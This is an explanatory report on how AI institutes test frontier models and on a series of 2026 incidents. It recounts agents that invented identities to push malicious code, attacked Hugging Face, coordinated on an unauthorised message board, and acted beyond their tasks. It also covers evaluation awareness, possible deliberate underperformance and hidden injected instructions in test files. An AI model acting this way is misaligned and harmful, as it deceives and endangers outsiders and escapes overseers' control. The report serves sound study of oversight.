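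Other tests measure what a model is inclined to do when nobody has told it to do harm. In a UK AISI test, GPT-6 Astra tried to slip malicious code into software projects in 29.2 percent of simulations, sometimes inventing false identities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The test touched no real systems. Unlike Zero Energy, which measured whether a model could break into a network when told to, this test measured whether a model would attack without authorisation. Keeping a capable model away from criminals does not help if the model takes harmful steps while working for an honest customer.

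### Joint tests by the international network

If one institute finds a model dangerous and another does not, a government will struggle to act on either result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run joint tests of AI agents to find out which of the testers' choices change the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks.

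Singapore's institute led the first set. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as getting a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. On average across languages, the larger model handled the tasks safely about 46 percent of the time and the smaller one about 23 percent.

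People assigned these scores, and two other models judged the same runs for comparison. One model disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judging models were usually more lenient. In some runs the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human judges counted this as a failure because the agent had started the task, while some of the judging models passed it because the agent had not finished.

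With disagreement this large, two institutes could give the same agent different scores just by choosing different judges. Using people does not remove the problem, since the human scorers also disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. Some scorers marked unclear runs as impossible to score, while others marked them as a pass or a fail.

UK AISI led the cyber tests and ran them with the European Commission's AI Office and Australia. The tests used 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode. The three bodies first ran both models under the same settings to make their set-ups consistent. Each then varied different settings to see how this affected the scores.

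The choice of tasks had the largest effect on success rates. One model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on Cybench. Rewording the agent's instructions and removing one of its tools had no significant effect in the main analysis. Doubling the token budget did not help either. One model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures on Cybench, but it had mostly been repeating itself. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clear effect on one model and little on the other.

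The results also depended on luck. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 39 tasks, and the other did so on 45. An institute that ran each task only once could easily end up with a different list of tasks the model can do. Five attempts gave nearly as much certainty as ten, which is useful for institutes with small budgets.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. Another task required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A search for the usual error messages found signs of such faults in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. A better model might have worked around these faults,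 so they do not explain every failure, but they could make a model look less capable than it is.

The results suggest that two institutes should get similar answers if they use the same tasks, settings and scoring rules, and could easily disagree if they choose their own. The settings that institutes argue about may matter less than the tasks. The results are fairly encouraging for cyber tests, where a computer does the scoring, but less so for tests of behaviour, because the institutes would first have to agree on what counts as safe.

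Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Less than three months later, UK AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. These findings need not contradict each other, since the targets were different and Zero Energy's set-up error made the attack easier. But a minister who saw only the two conclusions could reasonably think that one of them was wrong.

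### Harm in real use, and its causes

GPT-6 Astra launched an attack in 29.2 percent of the simulations, which UK AISI built to give it the opportunity. That figure does not measure how often the model would attack in ordinary use, just as a crash test at 30 miles an hour does not measure how many drivers will hit walls. Ordinary users may hardly ever put a model in that position, or may do so in ways that nobody has thought to simulate. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, UK AISI studied a behaviour in one of its December tests only after explicitly instructing models to produce it, and gave no figure for how often it happens in real use.

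A test score also does not show why a model behaved as it did, and finding the cause takes separate experiments. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK AISI test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and varied it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This may not have been an innocent mistake, because the model also often went ahead in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

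This is the closest AI testers have come to the Franklin Institute's steam experiments. The researchers tested a possible explanation for the failure by changing the conditions, and found that it did not fully account for the failure. Unlike the boiler experimenters, they also had a model's own account of its reasons to consider, and they found that such an account can be a poor guide to the cause.

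Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain the improvement, but the newer models might also have been more likely to realise that they were being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

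The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was, or behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. The company's investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judging model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to the choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

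cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, because the direction matters a great deal. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching will look safer than it is. But a model that thinks the people in a test are imaginary may behave worse than it would towards real ones, and then it will look more dangerous than it is.

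Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this, since Mythos 5 often attacked in cases where, if asked, it would say the harm was real.

Evaluation awareness affects some tests much more than others. A model cannot fake breaking into Zero Energy, so success shows real ability even if the model suspected a test. A failure is less informative, because a model could in principle do badly on purpose. Tests of behaviour are the most affected. If a model behaves well in 1,000 simulations but suspects a test in 960 of them, at most 40 runs resemble ordinary use, and those 40 may differ from the rest in other ways.

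One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. In the network's joint exercise, some agents noticed that they were in a simulation because the imitation tools did not work like real ones. But testers cannot safely let a model attack real people to see whether it would. UK AISI routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests until the July incident. Testers may learn more by running the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the model's behaviour. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, they have some reason to trust its other results.

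### What an AI hydrostatic test would need

The hydrostatic test in the 1852 Act had a defined procedure and a clear pass mark. Its link to the danger was also known, since the test strained the iron in the same way as steam pressure.

Zero Energy has a defined procedure that UK AISI can repeat, and plans to repeat, on another company's model. But nobody has said what result would be acceptable. The model's safeguards are also off during the test, so a "fail" would not mean that the version on sale was unsafe.

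The companies have thresholds that work a little like pass marks. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at this level. The rating brought stricter safeguards.

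But OpenAI chose the threshold, applies it and decides what follows. The threshold's wording also leaves a lot of room for argument. An inspector in 1852 could read 165 psi off a gauge, but two competent testers could disagree about whether a target was "hardened" or an attack was "new". OpenAI also says that employees could not use GPT-6 Astra until its behaviour had been evaluated, and that this process could block its use. That is closer to an inspection, but OpenAI is inspecting its own model.

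Tests of safeguards are probably the current tests most like the hydrostatic test, because they apply a known load to the finished product and look for leaks. Testers send a fixed set of dangerous requests to the version that the company plans to release and count how many it fulfils. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of one set of attempts to get round the rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The link to harm is also fairly direct, since a model that refuses a request has not helped with it.

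A regulator would still have to choose a pass mark. With a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, if ten such requests had independent chances of success, at least one would get through about 59 percent of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that refuses one request may well refuse the next for the same reason. The pass mark should therefore depend on both the share of single requests that the model refuses and the number of attempts a determined person can make before the company notices.

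The history of boiler regulation supports setting a rough pass mark for AI safeguards now. Congress required boilers to be tested at one and a half times their working pressure before engineers agreed on why boilers exploded. This was a practical margin that inspectors could apply the same way to every boat. The previous law had required inspections without any criteria, and the results were poor. A rough pass mark for AI safeguards would give companies a definite target and let outsiders check their work, and testers could raise it as they learned more. Without one, each company decides for itself what even a result as striking as Zero Energy's means for its own product.

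There is also a strong case for waiting. Unlike boilers, AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and can do better on a test after reading about it in training. Companies may train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, but if an institute keeps its questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the test is fair. Tests also go out of date quickly. UK AISI expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. A certificate based on last year's test might reassure people about a danger that the test no longer measures, much as de Havilland's pressure tests on the Comet reassured the company's engineers. UK AISI has good reason to say that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests.

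These objections are weaker for tests of safeguards against a known kind of misuse than for tests of how a model tends to behave, where nobody yet knows how much a perfect score depends on the model detecting signs that it is being tested. To test safeguards, an institute could keep a large, changing stock of requests, use a fresh sample for each model, and publish the method and pass mark but not the requests. A model might still recognise the test and refuse everything, so the institute could include harmless questions, which a model must answer to be worth selling, and fail any model that refused too many of them.

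## Reports of AI incidents and near misses

Testers can only set a model tasks they have thought of. In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing targeted real people in a way its testers had not anticipated. No one is known to have been harmed, so the episode counts as a near miss.

Near misses are valuable for learning before a major accident because they usually far outnumber accidents. Suppose a dangerous action by an AI agent has to get past three safeguards to do harm, and each safeguard independently stops 90% of the dangerous actions that reach it. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, the first safeguard stops 900, the second stops 90 and the third stops 9, leaving one that does harm. An investigator who collects every case that reached the last safeguard has ten to study, instead of only the one that did harm.

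A simple count of near misses is less useful because it rises whenever people become more willing to report them. Somebody also has to study the reports. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA was not using radar data to track close encounters between helicopters and airplanes.

A useful report describes what happened and in what order. It also gives the model's version, the tools and network access it had, its instructions, and which safeguards were on. These details matter more for AI than for aircraft, because the same model can behave very differently under different settings. The report should then list the contributing factors, including whatever limited the damage, and describe the corrective action in enough detail for others to check that it was taken.

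Organisations sometimes report their own incidents and near misses voluntarily. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described two security near misses. In March, outside attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR spent more on security as a result.

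### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. The testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July.

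AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept harmful code. It also tried to get other people, and their AI tools, to run such code. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

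The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

The test measured hacking skill, and general security monitoring found the attack three days after the behaviour began. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. UK AISI calls this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but that gives the test too much credit.

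### What the numbers mean

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

By Fisher's exact test, if Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would do at least this much worse only about 2 percent of the time. But the test assumes independent runs, and these were not independent because some agents built on what earlier ones had left. The number of actions is an even less reliable measure, since most of them came from one agent's sustained effort.

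The models would probably do such things far less often in ordinary use than in these tests. The testers had told the agents to hack, given them a very hard task and removed filters that the public versions have, and most users do none of this. But people run agents so often that even a low rate could matter. A rate 10,000 times lower than the one for Mythos 5 would still mean about 21 such runs in every million.

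One agent was enough to show that a model can set out to deceive real people without anyone telling it to, but the incident is weaker evidence of how often this happens. De Haven likewise needed only a few survivors to disprove the belief that long falls were always fatal. UK AISI says this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

### Contributing factors and changes

UK AISI named several factors, most of them its own choices. The table matches them to the changes it promised.

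| Contributing factor | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access | Finer network controls, and staff must justify any access |
| Nobody was monitoring the runs for this as they happened | Real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution | Extra checks that agents can solve each task as intended |
| Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone | Test designs that assume a model may exceed its task |
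| The agent kept looking for a way to reach its goal | The same, since UK AISI does not train the models |

The faulty instructions only partly explain this behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

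UK AISI's agents still had open internet access on 25 July, despite two recent warnings. On 21 July, AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The next day, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the UK government was looking into a case in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another company. UK AISI's agents did not break out of anything, but the OpenAI case was a good reason to reconsider their internet access.

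UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made its three main changes, to internet access, monitoring and test design, and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. The new checks may still miss some mistakes. In November, UK AISI was using the Zero Energy range, which also gave models more access than the testers intended, although only within a simulated network.

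The incident also led to further research. In late September UK AISI published its test of how often models such as GPT-6 Astra attempt this kind of attack in simulation. In October Järviniemi and colleagues reported that models from other developers showed similar problems in simulations of the original incident, though Mythos 5 did particularly badly. Replacing one model would therefore not have solved the problem.

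### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's incident was much larger. On 8 July the company began hacking experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

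Anthropic found four incidents, the earliest known from January 2026, in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside company, which CyberScoop's Derek Johnson identifies as Irregular. He reports that Irregular also disclosed related incidents involving other AI companies in the same test environment. A company that checks only its own records could miss a shared cause like this one, which is a good argument for reporting incidents to a central body.

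### When an evaluator investigates itself

In both company cases, involving outsiders helped reveal more. Early accounts of the OpenAI incident suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but the independent review put the number at about 700. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) and found three incidents. It found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. This doesn't mean the companies were hiding anything, since a first search of that much material can easily miss something.

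UK AISI has a conflict of interest because it designed the test that went wrong. It has a reason to blame the model, just as the Bureau of Air Commerce had a reason to blame the airline for the crash that killed Senator Cutting. UK AISI was fairly hard on itself, but it still decided what to examine and how to describe it.

Anthropic, by contrast, would look better if the test set-up were to blame, but its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), gives the same count of nine affected runs out of 43. XenoSpectrum reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Their agreement makes these facts more credible. It is less reassuring on questions that might embarrass both, such as whether anyone should have run the model with its filters off and open internet access.

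An independent reviewer could ask those questions. UK AISI said in August that it intended METR to carry out such a review and that they were still settling its scope. As of mid-November, the review was not on UK AISI's list of publications, and it does not appear to have come out.

METR would be more independent than UK AISI, but it also tests models for dangerous abilities and might sympathise with a fellow tester. On 31 August it said that an initial scan of its own tests for similar incidents had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

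METR's work on the OpenAI case shows what a voluntary inquiry can achieve. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They focused mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI could remove information from it, but the investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation was serious, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. A company with more to hide could refuse, as the steamboat owners did in 1830.

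### Who has to report what

Several governments now require AI companies to report some incidents, or may soon do so.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
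| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates, to the Commerce Secretary | 7 days; sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Bill |

These duties apply to companies that develop models, so an institute like UK AISI would not have to report an accident in its own tests.

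The European and Californian laws also mainly cover incidents that have already done harm. The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to certain harms, such as death, serious property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception. UK AISI's incident would probably not have qualified under either law, because it did no known harm and the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer.

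The proposed American law, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. According to his press release, carried by Capitol Releases, the United States has "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Developers would have to report AI behaviour such as evading human oversight, resisting shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report theft of a model, and certain dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons development or AI research. The Commerce Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

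The Secretary would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report.

The bill also covers near misses, which are events that were reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and were prevented only by luck or something else outside the developer's safeguards. The bill lists "the conduct of a third party" as one such outside factor, which fits the maintainer who refused the code. But Anthropic might have argued that one corrupted software project would not have been a serious enough risk.

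The bill would also exclude some behaviour that a test was designed to produce, provided the model was not in public use and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act if it were. UK AISI had not designed its test to make agents deceive strangers, so this exclusion probably would not have applied.

The near-miss clause leaves out disasters that the developer's own safeguards prevented, which is an important gap. In the earlier example, a company that owned all three safeguards would not have to report the nine cases in which only the last one worked. A case in which all but one of the safeguards failed is worth reporting, whoever owns the last one, though some limit is reasonable because nobody could study every request that a filter blocks.

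The bill would also do more to inform the government than to help it write rules. Reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company that supplied it or to take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. Companies would probably report more freely under these terms, but the bill would mainly help with the first of the four steps from inquiry to safety. The aviation law of 1934 struck a better balance by keeping findings out of lawsuits while allowing the government to publish them.

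The bill looks unlikely to pass. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Proposals for an accident board or confidential reporting

A law that requires companies to report incidents does not ensure that anyone will investigate them. After the Hugging Face attack, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, published an open letter asking Congress to open an inquiry at once. Congress could do so, as it did after the Cutting crash, but it would have to start afresh for each incident.

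Two advocates, Arnold and Llerena, proposed a permanent federal body modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams, they said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had OpenAI's consent. The new body could demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a government system for collecting reports of AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each already run a public database of incidents, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The Federation considers these databases too limited in scope and reliability for government use. They also draw heavily on news reports, so they are likely to omit near misses that companies do not disclose.

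Confidential reporting by individuals could fill part of that gap. American pilots can report close calls to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported in this way. A similar scheme for AI would let an engineer report a problem that a manager preferred to ignore. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because so few companies build frontier models that a detailed report might identify the team involved.

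One objection to all these proposals is that "AI accident" has no agreed definition. UK AISI's case could be counted as one incident, 10 affected runs or 19 actions, and OpenAI's as one attack or 700. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a critic, Thierer, who warned that disclosure rules can produce information that is not very useful and preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

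He is right that a vague duty would produce many useless reports. But aviation had the same problem in 1928, and NACA's committee agreed on definitions within a few months. The committee adopted a convention that a collision between two aircraft counted as one accident, and an AI board could adopt a similar one. A board could also start with a short list of clear cases, such as an agent gaining access to a real organisation's systems without permission, and add to it later.

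Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a full investigation may reveal how they train and run their models. The OpenAI review suggests that this problem is manageable, because the investigators saw unredacted transcripts and still published detailed findings. A public board could examine material in private and publish only what others need to prevent a similar incident. The board should have the final say on what to leave out, because a company might be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

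Legal liability is harder to deal with. Thierer warned that incident reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the legal risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. That may be true for a company that reports promptly and fixes the problem, but it is less likely to be true for one whose report shows that it ignored a warning.

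The usual solution is to keep reports and findings out of court, but this deprives victims of a source of evidence. The American bill reduces this problem by allowing people to sue on the basis of information they obtain independently. This will help them only if they can find such information, and much of what happened may be recorded only in the company's files.

Finally, an investigator may be unable to make a model repeat what it did, because its output is partly random and the company may have changed or withdrawn it. Aviation investigators cannot repeat a crash either, and the Comet inquiry instead combined wreckage from one aircraft with fatigue tests on another. AI investigators may have an advantage, because a transcript can record every command an agent gave, and they can run simulations many times to see how often the behaviour recurs. Järviniemi and colleagues ran such simulations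 for UK AISI's incident within three months.

Investigators of an AI incident need the same version of the model that was involved, along with its instructions, tools and settings. An AI accident board would therefore need the power to make a company preserve these as soon as it reports an incident, even if the model is an internal prototype that the company never planned to release.

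## The powers and independence of AI institutes

A law could let an accident board order a company to preserve a model after an incident, but most AI institutes can only request this. They also depend on companies' goodwill for access to models, may need permission to publish their findings, and cannot turn those findings into rules themselves.

### Access to new models

Voluntary access has worked fairly well for UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. UK AISI had no legal right to demand access.

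According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. That is also the time between the first news report of the request, on 24 September, and a report of the White House's reversal, on 11 October, so the interruption may have been slightly longer or shorter. Seventeen days could be long enough to miss a model altogether. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended only four days before OpenAI published its safety report on the model.

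The US government understandably wanted to review new models first, since a new model might be able to attack American systems. But doing two reviews in sequence takes longer than doing them at the same time, and a company in a hurry to release its model may not wait for the second.

A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request, but it might not have been enough. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by delaying its British releases. The condition also would not cover a model that a company used only internally in California.

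The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a broader voluntary scheme, in which companies may give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Thirty days would be plenty of time for many tests, but it is a maximum, and companies do not have to give any early access.

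### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now have closer access than government testers usually get. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, describes agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

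Evaluators who work inside a company can see dangers that arise before a model is ready for release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so tests of finished products would not have included it. An evaluator already inside the company might at least have known about the experiment.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. An institute with access only to the finished models might have noticed the faster progress, but it would have had much more trouble explaining it.

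Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can write a critical report, but no law obliges Anthropic to act on it or to let METR's staff continue working there.

Closer access also has drawbacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that access to technical information improves an auditor's work but increases the risk of leaks. Using in-house auditors reduces that risk but raises doubts about their independence. Embedded evaluators fall between external and in-house auditors because they have a separate employer but may come to share a company's assumptions after months of working alongside its staff. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI,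 which helps it compare them but means that a weakness in its methods could affect both assessments.

Government testers still have one clear advantage, which is that they can use national security expertise and information in their tests, as the AI Security Institute argued in 2024. A private evaluator might know exactly what a model can do without knowing which enemy is trying to do it.

### Why the American centre stopped publishing

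Until June 2026 CAISI published some of its findings, including research on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. The pause therefore affected the second of the four steps, making the findings known, more than the first.

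There is good evidence that CAISI stopped publishing its research, although the Journal relied on unnamed sources and the White House's statement to the newspaper did not directly address the pause. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners, such as the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre and then published.

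The executive order also gave other agencies a large part in testing. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the order assigns a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

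Some of this is worth keeping secret, because a developer could train a model on published test questions, and a detailed account of a successful attack might help a criminal. These risks justify withholding the questions and techniques, but usually not the conclusions. UK AISI published success rates, times and costs for Zero Energy, which reveal very little about how to break into anything. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also describes an order mainly about cybersecurity, while CAISI's work includes biology and chemistry. A general pause on CAISI's reports therefore withholds more than is needed to protect cyber secrets.

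Budd made a different argument for publication, that it helps American companies compete. Businesses can use the centre's reports to avoid unsafe foreign models, and other researchers can build on its methods. The current administration may find this more persuasive than an argument about the public's right to know.

The administration has kept the rules of the new testing scheme secret as well. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details were confidential. The White House finalised the scheme's voluntary framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Democrats were still asking about it in October, as *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported.

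The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what companies have agreed to do or whether they are doing it.

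### Who controls the American centre

The pause came during a longer struggle over who runs the centre. When it became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Lutnick still wanted CAISI to evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure they met national security standards, so the centre kept its testing role under a narrower mandate.

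In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader.

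The White House has become more involved in running CAISI. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. According to the Journal, Cairncross was among the officials who later told CAISI to stop publishing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press said the next month that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

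Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Both could happen, and the centre might then run more tests but have less freedom to report the results.

Nobody has produced evidence that officials altered the result of an AI test, but the safeguards against this are getting weaker. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the Commerce Department had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a dispute over population research, but the department also oversees the AI centre. Without published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if somebody changed a result.

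The Commerce Department had a similar conflict of interest when it investigated air crashes. Congress responded by creating an independent Air Safety Board, which lasted only until 1940.

### What companies can keep out of a report

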